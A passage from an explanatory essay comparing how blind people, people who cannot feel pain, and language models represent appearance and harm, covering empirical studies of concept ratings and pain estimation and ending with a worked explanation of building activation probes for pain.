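| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | How consistently sighted people described it (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
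| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, the easiest feature to describe, and most about shape, which sighted people described at length and in many different ways. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, one would expect the opposite.

Blind people's mistakes also suggest that they infer what animals look like. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half correctly answered that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants, most of whom chose skin. Inference worked better than sight here because shark scales are too fine to see easily.

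Inference worked less well for details. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. The two groups' average size rankings were nearly identical, yet individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted sample only about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a later study of how blind and sighted people mime and describe things, similarly found that the two groups shared general knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all for animals.

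Kim and colleagues admit they can't fully rule out another explanation, also from Locke. Blind people know what "round" means from touch, but have nothing similar for "white". The blind participants may have done well on shape because they had felt other shapes, much as a reader can imagine a prison cell by starting from a night in hospital. If so, the result gives less reason to think a model could do the same, since it has never touched anything round.

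Colour is a better test because only sight detects it. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, examines knowledge of colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments, which had 20 participants blind from birth and 19 sighted participants.

When the researchers asked for a common colour for a banana, only half the blind participants said "yellow", while almost all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less confident about two books. They also made similar judgments about objects nobody had seen, such as the green gems used for power and the yellow devices used to spray chemicals on an imaginary island. Both groups gave similar explanations for objects' colours.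 When the colour had a purpose, about half of each group cited convention and about a quarter said it made the object easier to see.

Many blind people didn't know the colour of a banana but understood why bananas vary less in colour than cars do. Locke's blind man, in the marigold example, knew the word for the colour but nothing about how colour works.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Another group had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. The blind participants' estimates followed these ratings about as closely as the sighted participants' did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. One blind participant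 explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract their attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

People can know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. This difference matters for Harding's test, which counts information as a representation only if the system uses it. A model could similarly answer correctly that isolation harms prisoners, then, without mentioning the harm, draw up a timetable that keeps a prisoner alone for 23 hours a day.

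If knowledge of harm works like knowledge of appearance, someone who has never experienced a harm should be good at inferring it when it follows from the kind of situation. She can infer that a man locked up alone will be bored and frightened, and that forty days will be worse than four. She should do worse when the facts are less predictable. Judging by the damage to the skin, she would expect a deep burn to hurt more than a shallow one, but it can hurt less because it destroys nerve endings. She could learn this from a doctor, just as a blind person can learn from others that bananas are yellow, but a patient with both burns would notice it without being told.

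### People who cannot feel pain

Colour is neither good nor bad for the person who sees it, so blind people's understanding of it may be a poor guide to how well someone can understand suffering they have never felt. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are a closer comparison, and the nearest real equivalent of the Mary who has never felt pain. Most of them lack working versions of the thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. They can break a bone without feeling it, and Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a report of a woman who often noticed a burn only when she smelled it.

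Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist in Paris, and his colleagues tested how such people judge the pain of others in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). They compared patients with people who feel pain normally on three tasks:

- **Situations in words.** Participants heard or read descriptions of imaginary painful situations and rated the pain. The patients' ratings did not differ from those of the comparison group.
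- **Faces.** Participants judged whether people were in pain from their expressions. The two groups were very similar.
- **Video clips without emotional cues.** Participants watched painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. The patients gave significantly lower ratings, varied more from one another and had weaker aversive reactions.

The first result counts strongly against the view that a person must have felt pain to recognise it. The patients had learned from the people around them which events hurt and roughly how much. The task also resembles what a language model does, since it involves judging situations described in words.

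The third result suggests that experience may help people judge pain when the injured person doesn't show it. Someone who has shut her own hand in a drawer knows that it hurts even if the person on the screen keeps a straight face. The patients had no such memory and tended to underrate the pain when there was no grimace or cry. They did well with verbal descriptions, perhaps because a phrase such as "trapped finger" names a familiar injury, and they had learned from conversation how much it usually hurts. With a silent clip, they had to work out both what the injury was and how bad it was. If this is right, a model should have most trouble when its source neither names the harm nor describes anyone's reaction to it, as with the prison log that records only that a man "declined exercise".

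The comparison group's ratings are also an imperfect standard of accuracy, so the patients' lower ratings are not necessarily wrong. The best check would be what the injured person reported. The patients probably did underestimate the pain, since people who have felt pain are better placed to judge a silent injury, but people who share an experience can still agree on a wrong judgment of it.

The patients' judgments of pain depended strongly on how much emotional empathy they had, unlike those of the comparison group. Danziger's team concluded that people can perceive and empathize with others' pain without having normal experience of pain themselves. They added that people without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

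In 2009 Danziger's team published a brain-imaging study that suggests how patients who cannot feel pain understand it in others. According to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the researchers showed the patients pictures such as a finger caught in a pair of shears and a man's face contorted in pain. Danziger had expected a huge difference between the patients and other people, but two regions that respond when people feel pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, were active in both groups to a similar degree.

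A popular theory holds that people understand another person's pain by reproducing it in themselves, using the same brain cells as when they are hurt. Patients who had never been in pain had nothing to reproduce, yet two of their brain regions responded normally to other people's pain, so this response can't depend on having felt pain. The response may not be specific to pain either, since some researchers think these regions respond to anything important or striking. The scans could not show whether reproduction happens elsewhere in the brain, because interference from nearby bone prevented the team from measuring the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

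The patients did differ in some midline brain regions that people use to take another's perspective. In *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, Newton (2013) reports that activity there rose with empathy scores in the patients but not in the comparison group. According to The Psychologist, the team suggested that the patients used emotional perspective-taking to compensate for being unable to simulate how the injury feels.

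Gerrans discusses similar evidence from people born without a limb. When they see that limb hurt on someone else, the resulting brain activity is confined to regions involved in emotional empathy, and a review he cites attributes their understanding to inference. He takes this to mean that thinking about other people's pain can cause distress without any signal of bodily damage. So people can understand pain in more than one way, but this one still involves feeling distress, which a model may not feel.

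### Dulling a person's own pain

Opposing evidence comes from people who feel pain normally. If people draw on their own pain to understand someone else's, temporarily reducing their pain should also weaken their response to the other person's.

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier, 2017) reports an experiment with 20 healthy volunteers, three of whom the researchers later excluded because of movement or noisy data. An anaesthetist hypnotised the volunteers to make their right hands less sensitive. While the volunteers lay in a scanner, the researchers applied heat to that hand, then showed them photographs of other people's hands in painful and painless surgical situations. Each volunteer did both tasks under hypnosis and in a normal state.

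Hypnosis raised the temperature at which the volunteers reported pain by 1.3 degrees on average. Normally, the painful photographs produced more activity than the painless ones in the anterior insula, the amygdala and other brain regions that respond to pain. Under hypnosis, the researchers found no significant difference in this network.

The effect seems to be specific to pain, rather than a result of hypnosis making people drowsy or inattentive. The volunteers also had to press a button whenever they saw a left hand, and they were about as fast and accurate under hypnosis as before. Occasional pictures of other body parts still produced strong responses. However, hypnosis might also have made the volunteers calmer about unpleasant things in general.

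Rütgen and colleagues reported a similar result in 2015 with a placebo painkiller. Braboszcz and colleagues note that the placebo reduced activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex both when people felt pain and when they empathised with someone else's. Another imaging study found instead that the brain activity of people watching pain had more to do with perspective-taking than with bodily feeling. Braboszcz and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the difference, since participants in that study had to imagine the injury happening to themselves or judge whether someone was suffering, while their own volunteers were only looking for left hands.

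The hypnosis study offers limited evidence about understanding because nobody asked the volunteers how much the hands in the photographs hurt. Even under hypnosis, they would surely have known that a scalpel cutting into a hand is painful. The study found that they responded less strongly to pain, which may affect whether people are moved by it, but not that anyone failed to recognise it.

The results from the patients and the volunteers are also compatible. People who feel pain may normally rely on their own pain when they see someone hurt, and have no practised substitute when hypnosis removes it. People born without pain have had their whole lives to develop one, just as a blind person has had years to learn to cross a room that a blindfolded sighted person would stumble through. Braboszcz and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the patients' brains. The analgesia studies are good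 evidence about how most people respond to pain, but the patients are a counterexample to the claim that experience is required.

### Whether having been through it helps

Even if experience isn't required, it could still make people better judges. Many former patients and prisoners believe that only someone who has been through the same thing can really understand, and charities often recruit volunteers on that basis. But having suffered might teach a person details that outsiders miss, make her more sympathetic, or leave her too occupied with her own troubles to attend to anyone else's.

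Newton cites evidence that people's brains respond more strongly to another's pain if they have had that kind of pain themselves. He doesn't think a stronger response is always better. Doctors whose feelings are too easily aroused may give worse care, and doctors learn to blunt their feelings, though one who goes too far will seem callous. A strong response can also be inaccurate. A woman who found kidney stones agonising might wince at every patient who has them and overestimate the pain of mild cases.

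Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found that 15 people with spinal cord injuries and chronic pain reported less empathy than 15 healthy people. On a questionnaire of 28 statements about how they usually respond to others, the injured participants averaged 55 and the healthy participants about 68. The injured participants scored lower both on taking other people's perspectives and on feeling concern for them.

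Participants also saw pictures of a hand touched by a needle or a cotton bud, and classified each as painful or not painful as fast as they could. The injured participants took longer over the needles (942 milliseconds compared with 790), but not over the cotton buds. Galli and colleagues interpret the delay as a weaker reaction to another person's pain.

They also found that people who had found their chronic pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months reported less empathic concern (a correlation of −0.62). Pain during the last week was not clearly related to empathic concern. One explanation they discuss is that people in constant pain come to see another person's pain as a threat to themselves and turn their attention inwards.

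These results don't show that suffering makes people worse at understanding it. The groups were small, and a spinal injury changes much besides a person's experience of pain, including how the body signals to the brain. The questionnaire records how empathic people think they are, so scores also depend on how modest they are. An earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries reported taking others' perspectives more than healthy people did, though it didn't take chronic pain into account.

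The pictures can't show who understands pain better either, because participants were about 96% accurate overall. A harder task might separate the groups, such as predicting how patients will rate the pain of two similar operations. Researchers could check predictions from people who had been through an operation, and from people who hadn't, against the patients' own ratings. If experience supplies fine detail, as sight does for the sizes of bears and cows, it should help most when the two operations are almost equally painful.

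The results count against the idea that experience reliably brings both understanding and concern. People with chronic pain know what pain is like as well as anyone does, yet this group reported less concern for others than people without chronic pain did. So even if knowing what pain is like requires feeling it, a machine that came to feel pain would not necessarily judge other people's pain more kindly or perceptively.

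### What the people in these studies had already felt

The comparison with language models is limited because everyone in these studies had probably felt something bad, while a model may never have felt anything.

*Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a 32-year-old woman with congenital insensitivity to pain. In childhood she broke bones and burned herself severely without feeling pain. About three weeks after her younger brother died suddenly, when she was anxious and emotionally overwhelmed, she had an intense headache, the only physical pain of her life. Her case shows that a person who has never felt physical pain can still have experienced other kinds of harm, because she was already anxious and had already lost her brother before the headache began.

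Danziger thinks that patients who can't feel physical pain may relate the pain they see in others to emotional pain they have felt, according to Science News. If so, they don't understand pain from descriptions alone, but have what Cath calls silver knowledge, built from related experiences such as grief and fear. They can also learn from their own injuries. A boy who can't feel a broken leg still finds that he can't walk on it, and sees his frightened parents take him to hospital.

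Blind people provide a stronger case for learning without related experience, since touch and hearing offer nothing similar to colour. But they still have other senses to build on, as Helen Keller did. Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4, which, they point out, had no senses to build on. Its estimates resembled people's but didn't match them exactly.

The patients who rated painful situations normally are therefore good evidence that people can recognise a harm without having had the same sensation. None of these studies tests the looser claim that people must have felt something bad to recognise harm, because that would require a person who had never been in pain, frightened, lonely or sad.

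The closest medical condition may be pain asymbolia, in which people report pain but aren't distressed by it. Gerrans describes six such patients who didn't pull away from painful stimuli, five of whom also didn't react to verbal threats. But brain damage causes the condition, so pain presumably upset these people earlier in their lives, and they could remember it. A language model, unlike these patients, may have extensive information about harm without any bad experience, so evidence on the looser claim has to come from testing models themselves.

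## How closely models match people on bodily and emotional concepts

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, for example on how pleasant their meanings are or how much people experience them by touch. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare the answers. The four views make different predictions about where the model's answers will differ from people's.

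If representing a concept requires experience, models should fall furthest short of people on words whose meaning depends on the body or on feeling, such as "limp" and "grief". If testimony conveys part of an experience, models should come closer to people on experiences that people describe fully. If the structure of language is enough, a large model should come close to people on anything that affects how they use words. If the main obstacle is what the written record leaves out, models should do worst on whatever people seldom write about, bodily or not.

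Explanations based on a model's lack of experience and those based on gaps in its training text sometimes predict the same result. People rarely describe how they use their legs to climb stairs, so if a model matched people poorly on this, either explanation could account for it.

### What a correlation measures

Most of the studies report a correlation between a model's answers and people's. It is 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's from word to word, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The usual formula is:

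r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is people's average rating of a word, y is the model's rating, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the words, and the sums are over the words. Adding two points to all the model's ratings, or halving them, leaves r unchanged. A high correlation therefore shows that a model rates grief as more emotional than teaspoons, as people do, but the model could still rate both much too low.

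Two groups of people don't agree perfectly, so researchers estimate how well one group's answers would correlate with another's and treat that correlation as a ceiling for models.

### Feelings, senses and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models rated about 4,400 English words on 18 dimensions. Six dimensions concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movement of different body parts. The other seven include valence (how good or bad the thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is).

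The models' ratings matched people's most closely on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), which one might expect to depend on feeling. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported much lower correlations for how far people experience a word through actions of the foot or leg, at 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

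Xu and colleagues also compared individual runs of a model with individual people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general dimensions, they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. One of the four for the senses was on sensations inside the body, the dimension closest to physical pain.

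Psychologists had published both sets of human ratings by 2020, so the models may have memorised some of them. But memorising should have raised the scores for movement as much as those for valence, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

The models fell short on the body's movements, as the view that experience is required predicts, but not on whether things are good or bad. Rating "torture" as bad is easy for anyone who has read about it, and Mary could have done it before her accident. Defenders of the view can make this point in reply, but they then concede that a model can recognise bad things without having felt any.

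The results for movement are harder to interpret. Trott describes a theory that people understand a sentence such as "Sam kicked the ball" partly by reusing the brain circuits that control kicking. He thinks there is good evidence that this happens, but less clear evidence that understanding depends on it. Xu and colleagues note that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words, which suggests that experience of moving matters. Another explanation they offer is that people seldom describe their movements, so models have little to learn from.

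Training on images seems to have helped models match people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. GPT-3.5's ratings of how strongly people experience a word by sight correlated with people's own ratings at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76. Across all 18 dimensions, GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on those where people's ratings were more closely related to their ratings for sight. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

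Although GPT-4 had never touched anything, it also did better on touch, perhaps because pictures show whether a surface is rough or smooth. The companies changed other things between these models and published few details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

When asked how much they experienced words by sensing or moving, the models kept answering that they had no biological body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" do. The ratings are estimates of what others experience, which is all someone with Cath's bronze knowledge could offer.

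### A text-only model beside blind and sighted people

If pictures make a difference, a model trained only on text should resemble blind people more than sighted people in what it knows about appearance. Hauptman and colleagues compared all three by asking how many colours various objects were likely to have.

Overall, the text-only version of GPT-4 was equally close to blind and sighted people. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual participants in each group. Blind participants agreed more closely with sighted people than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.59.

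Hauptman and colleagues also compared 30 pairs of objects with the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, by how many more colours people and GPT-4 gave to one than to the other. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's at 0.60, but with sighted people's at only 0.23, which could be chance. Blind people's differences correlated with sighted people's at 0.51. The researchers conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways, but with only 30 pairs, the contrast between these correlations is suggestive at most.

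GPT-4 explained one of its estimates by writing that most of the instruction manuals "I've seen" have a base colour and an accent colour. It had learned about manuals from people who had seen them, but had not seen any itself. Its explanations are therefore a poor guide to how it reached its estimates. Likewise, if an assistant wrote about pain as though it remembered some, its account would be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

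Text can also mislead a model about ordinary things. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which smaller models sometimes called bananas green, apparently because writers mention a thing's colour more often when it is unusual. Accounts of illness could mislead a model similarly if patients describe strange pains and leave out the dull ache they have every day.

### What models list when nobody mentions feelings

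In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also gave 21 models a task that, unlike a rating question, didn't specify what to consider. In an earlier study, people had listed whatever came to mind when they read abstract nouns. The models did the same for 293 of those nouns, translated from German, and gave four properties for each. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as examples for "sympathy".

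Another language model sorted the properties into things people can sense, such as a hug; social properties, such as friends; inner states and emotions, such as joy; and purely verbal associations, such as the sun. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer inner states and emotions.

Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether models mention inner states for the same words as people. For each word, they calculated what share of the properties people gave were inner states, did the same for the model, and correlated the two shares across all the words. They repeated this for the other categories and averaged the four correlations. A model that mentioned inner states half as often as people, but for the same words, could still have scored 1 on that category. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on inner states, at 0.46, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.21.

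The same 21 models also rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions by scoring their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Their ratings were much closer to people's.

| Task | Best model | Its average correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties of abstract nouns | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Give five clues to abstract words | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.91 |
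| Give five clues to concrete words | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | above 0.9 |
| Rate nouns on 14 named dimensions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

*The Grounding Gap* gives two figures for the ceiling on the rating task, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The best model is somewhat behind people by the first figure but nearly matches them by the second.

Larger models did not do better at listing. Qwen3 8B, a small model, came second with 0.37, and Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.20, behind its own 4B version. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though different companies built them.

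Larger models matched people better on some of the ratings. On the senses, Gemma's correlation with people rose from −0.09 in the 4B version to 0.70 in the 27B version, and several of the strongest models exceeded 0.85. Part of the sensory shortfall that Xu and colleagues found may therefore have disappeared as models improved. On emotional and social dimensions, even the smallest models did fairly well, with correlations of at least 0.58. Movement remained a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.88 on the senses but only 0.12 on movement.

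In the listing task, people's answers came from one study and the models' from another, so differences in how the two teams applied the categories could lower the match. But when Chlapanis and colleagues had a person re-sort the answers of three models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. The German nouns don't explain the result either, because the models did just as badly on the task with clues, which used English words.

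The ceiling of 0.97 is also very demanding, because it comes from comparing the average of one panel of people with the average of another, which evens out individual differences. One person listing four properties would fall short of it too.

Even on concrete words, the best model reached only 0.53, far below people, although Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how models respond to open-ended requests, whether the word is abstract or concrete.

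### Why the two tasks give different results

When a question names emotion, the model only has to judge how strongly a word relates to it. In the listing task, the model has to choose four properties from everything it could mention, and its choice depends on how it tends to answer as well as on what it has learned.

People may find it easier to stay consistent across the two tasks. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a suggestion that people have a core of meaning for each word, provided by sensing and moving, that stays much the same from task to task. A language model computes a word's meaning from the surrounding text, so a different question could change which parts of the meaning it uses. The suggestion dates from the time of GPT-3 and concerns concrete things rather than feelings. It would explain why models give such different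 results on the two tasks, but a tendency to give dictionary-like answers would also explain this.

Chlapanis and colleagues also used a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features to study two of the smaller Gemma models. They looked for features that were more active for words people had rated highly on a given dimension. For most dimensions, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the prompts asked the model only to list properties. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to inner states in the 4B model, the share of inner states in its lists rose by 9.4%. So information about feelings was present while the model listed properties and could affect what it listed, although the features also responded to some unrelated words.

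### Estimating pain and distress from people's own accounts

Single words are very different from an account like the prisoner's. In a closer test, a model reads what someone has written about their own pain and estimates how severe it is, and researchers compare the estimate with the severity the writer reported separately.

In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a set of 43 accounts in Spanish by people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how severe each writer's pain and suffering were and how much the illness disrupted their life. Its scores were close to those of two pain specialists, with a typical error of 1.2 points for severity and 1.4 for disruption. It tended to overestimate both slightly, and its scores varied less from patient to patient than the specialists'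 did.

GPT-4's scores matched the writers' own reports less closely, correlating at 0.43 to 0.49 with their answers to a questionnaire about their symptoms and difficulties. Some of the mismatch may not be GPT-4's error, because the questionnaire covered the previous seven days, while many of the accounts covered years.

Some of the agreement may also come from copying. GPT-4 gave one patient a severity score of 4 and explained that the patient's pain level had fallen to between 3 and 4, so it may have needed only to find the number. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a pilot in which four models assessed written cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two models returned that number every time, and the other two did so 83% and 61% of the time. The researchers then removed the ratings from the cases. Studies of whether models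 understand accounts of pain would also benefit from removing them.

Numbers are less likely to help the models in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). For about two weeks, 108 people recorded a one-minute daily diary about the most significant event of the day, and separately rated their feelings and behaviour. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts, which averaged 120 words. The researchers told the models to answer as if they were the participant, and averaged the models' scores.

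The models did best on negative feelings, such as worry. Their scores correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.61 for differences between people, but only 0.43 for differences between one person's bad days and better ones. A diary of one event leaves out most of the day, so even a perfect reader's scores would not reach a correlation of 1.

Models can do better when the person has answered questions about the problem, since an interviewer can ask about things a diarist would leave out. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports a study in which a model's estimates of social anxiety severity, based on interviews, correlated at 0.79 with scores on a standard scale.

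Any reader has trouble with what people leave out. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, a model could identify depressed patients moderately well from sentences they had completed about themselves and other topics. But it missed one patient who was trying to present a positive image and another who wrote rather superficially. A reader who has been depressed might notice more in accounts like these, but the study doesn't show whether one would.

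*Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives of children* reports that two older models trained on children's accounts of trauma predicted the severity of the children's symptoms less accurately than guessing the average for every child. The accounts may have contained too little information, or the models may have been too weak to use it.

The studies of adults show that current models can estimate people's distress from their words well above chance, but they don't show whether experience would improve the estimates.

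### Whether the knowledge is missing, unused or hidden by style

The results on movement suggest that models lack some knowledge that people get from having bodies. Even strong recent models match people poorly when asked explicitly about movement, so the problem can't be only that they fail to mention it. But people write little about their movements, and a model trained on more text about them might improve without having a body.

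Missing knowledge is a worse explanation for the shortage of emotions in the lists. The same models rate emotional words much as people do, and they estimate negative feelings from diaries fairly well. They might still lack knowledge of what the feelings are like, which neither task tests. But someone with only bronze knowledge of grief could mention it as readily as a widow does.

Chlapanis and colleagues think that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do unless asked. Their findings about the internals of the Gemma models support this. In a related case, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found that models did not report a pain state that researchers had added to their activations, though some learned to do so with training. Unused knowledge could matter a good deal in practice. For example, a model that can explain why isolation harms prisoners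 might still draw up a timetable that keeps one alone for 23 hours a day.

The shortage could also come from the style that assistants are trained to use. Developers train them to give clear and useful answers, and an assistant that has learned to explain words might respond to "justice" with "law" and "fairness" where a person thinks of a time she was cheated. Chlapanis and colleagues instead attribute the shortage to text-prediction training, which rewards a model for learning which words go together. But the models they list include no base model, so their results can't separate the two causes. Xu and colleagues doubt that assistant training changes their own findings much, though they admit they can't examine its effects in models whose developers keep the details secret.

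Researchers could compare assistants with the base models they were trained from. A base model may not follow instructions, but it could continue a page of people's lists. If its lists mentioned feelings as often as people's do, the later training would be the likely reason assistants mention them less, and developers could try to correct it. If the base model left feelings out too, the cause would more likely be the training text or how models learn from it. Researchers could also ask assistants to list what comes to mind for a particular person remembering a particular day, which might bring out feelings that a noun alone does not.

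## How a representation of harm is probed

A model's answers often can't show whether it lacks information about feelings or only fails to use it, so researchers also use probes to look for the information in its activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans to work out what the brain represents at a given moment. Researchers who probe a model have the advantage of being able to read every number it computes.

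Researchers often build a probe for harm by comparing two sets of sentences. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) uses this method to look for pain, and Sofroniew and colleagues use a version of it for emotions.

### Writing the sentences

Researchers first write sentences in which somebody suffers, such as "I shut my hand in the car door" or "My brother died on Tuesday", and controls that resemble them but describe no suffering. If the harm sentences were all about prisons and the controls were not, the probe would probably detect prisons rather than suffering.

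Tagliabue and colleagues wrote several kinds of control sentences that each share one property with pain. Some describe a threat that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and others describe anger or disgust. Some describe things going badly, such as taxes, or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt, such as lying under a weighted blanket. The researchers also included neutral sentences, such as one about a train entering a station. They wrote one version of the sentences to a rigid template, changing only a word or two, and another in freer language. A template keeps the sentences closely matched, but a probe may then work only on sentences of that form.

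The choice of controls also determines which concept the researchers are looking for. Suppose a surgeon operates on the wrong finger while the patient's hand is numb, so the patient is harmed but feels no pain. Researchers looking for suffering should use a sentence describing this case as a control, or save it for a later test. Researchers looking for harm in the broad sense should put it with the harm sentences, along with Nagel's case of the secretly betrayed man. The formulas are the same either way. The worked example below probes for felt harm, so it treats a painless injury as a control.

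### From activations to a direction

The researchers then run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer. They use either the average over all the tokens (pieces of text) or the activation at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Tagliabue and colleagues ended every sentence with "I feel:" and read the activation at the colon, because this separated pain from the controls most clearly.

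Next they average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = m_H − m_C

Here m_H is the mean activation for the harm sentences, m_C is the mean for the controls, and v is the raw direction. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, including the words "I feel:".

Other differences between the sets may remain in v. The harm sentences might happen to be more medical, or more formal. To reduce this problem, the researchers find the directions along which the controls differ most from one another, called principal components. None of the controls describes suffering, so these differences should have nothing to do with it. If u₁ to u_k are those directions, each of length 1, the researchers subtract the part of v that lies along them and rescale what is left to length 1:

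w = v − Σ (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

ŵ = w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two lists and adding the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Tagliabue et al. and Sofroniew et al. both removed enough components to account for half the variation, though Sofroniew et al. took theirs from emotionally neutral transcripts.

A new sentence with activation h then gets the score

s(h) = ŵ · h

This is how far its activation lies along the cleaned direction, or its projection.

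Subtracting the controls can also remove part of the concept. Fear and pain are both unpleasant, so if many of the controls are frightening, the subtraction removes some of what fear and pain share. Any low similarity later found between the pain and fear directions is then partly a result of the subtraction, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison.

### A worked example

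Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the mean activation is (3, 2) for the harm sentences and (1, 1) for the controls. The raw direction is

v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

Suppose also that the controls differ from one another mostly in the second number, perhaps because some use medical language and others don't. The direction to remove is then u = (0, 1). Since u · v = 1, removing it from v gives (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0), which is (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

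In one new sentence, a man describes the pain in his back. In another, a surgeon cuts a tendon in a patient's numbed hand.

| Sentence | Activation | Score on raw direction (2, 1) | Score on cleaned direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | (2.5, 0) | 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 0 = 5 | 2.5 |
| Injury without pain | (1.5, 3) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 6 | 1.5 |

Only the order within each column matters. The raw direction ranks the painless injury above the pain because the sentence about the surgeon contains many medical words. The cleaned direction is not affected by those words and ranks the pain first.

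Cleaning can also make a probe worse. If the controls had differed mostly in the first number, the researchers would have removed (1, 0) and kept (0, 1). The painless injury would then have scored 3 and the pain 0. This could happen if someone carelessly included controls in which people were in varying amounts of pain.

### Testing the direction on new sentences

The probe's success on the sentences used to train it means little. When activations contain several thousand numbers, some direction almost always separates 200 sentences perfectly into two groups, even if researchers assign the groups by tossing a coin. They therefore need to test the probe on sentences they held out of training.

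One method is to divide the sentences into five parts, build the direction from four, use it to score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. Researchers should choose the layer in the same way, because if they try forty layers and report the best, that layer may have scored highest only by chance.

A test on randomly held-out sentences can still be too easy, since a burned hand in the test sentences will resemble a burned arm in the sentences used to build the direction. A harder test leaves out a whole kind of suffering, for instance by building the direction from injuries and humiliations and testing it on bereavement.

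Studies often report the result as the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the share of all harm–control pairs in which the harm sentence scores higher, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / (number of harm sentences × number of controls)

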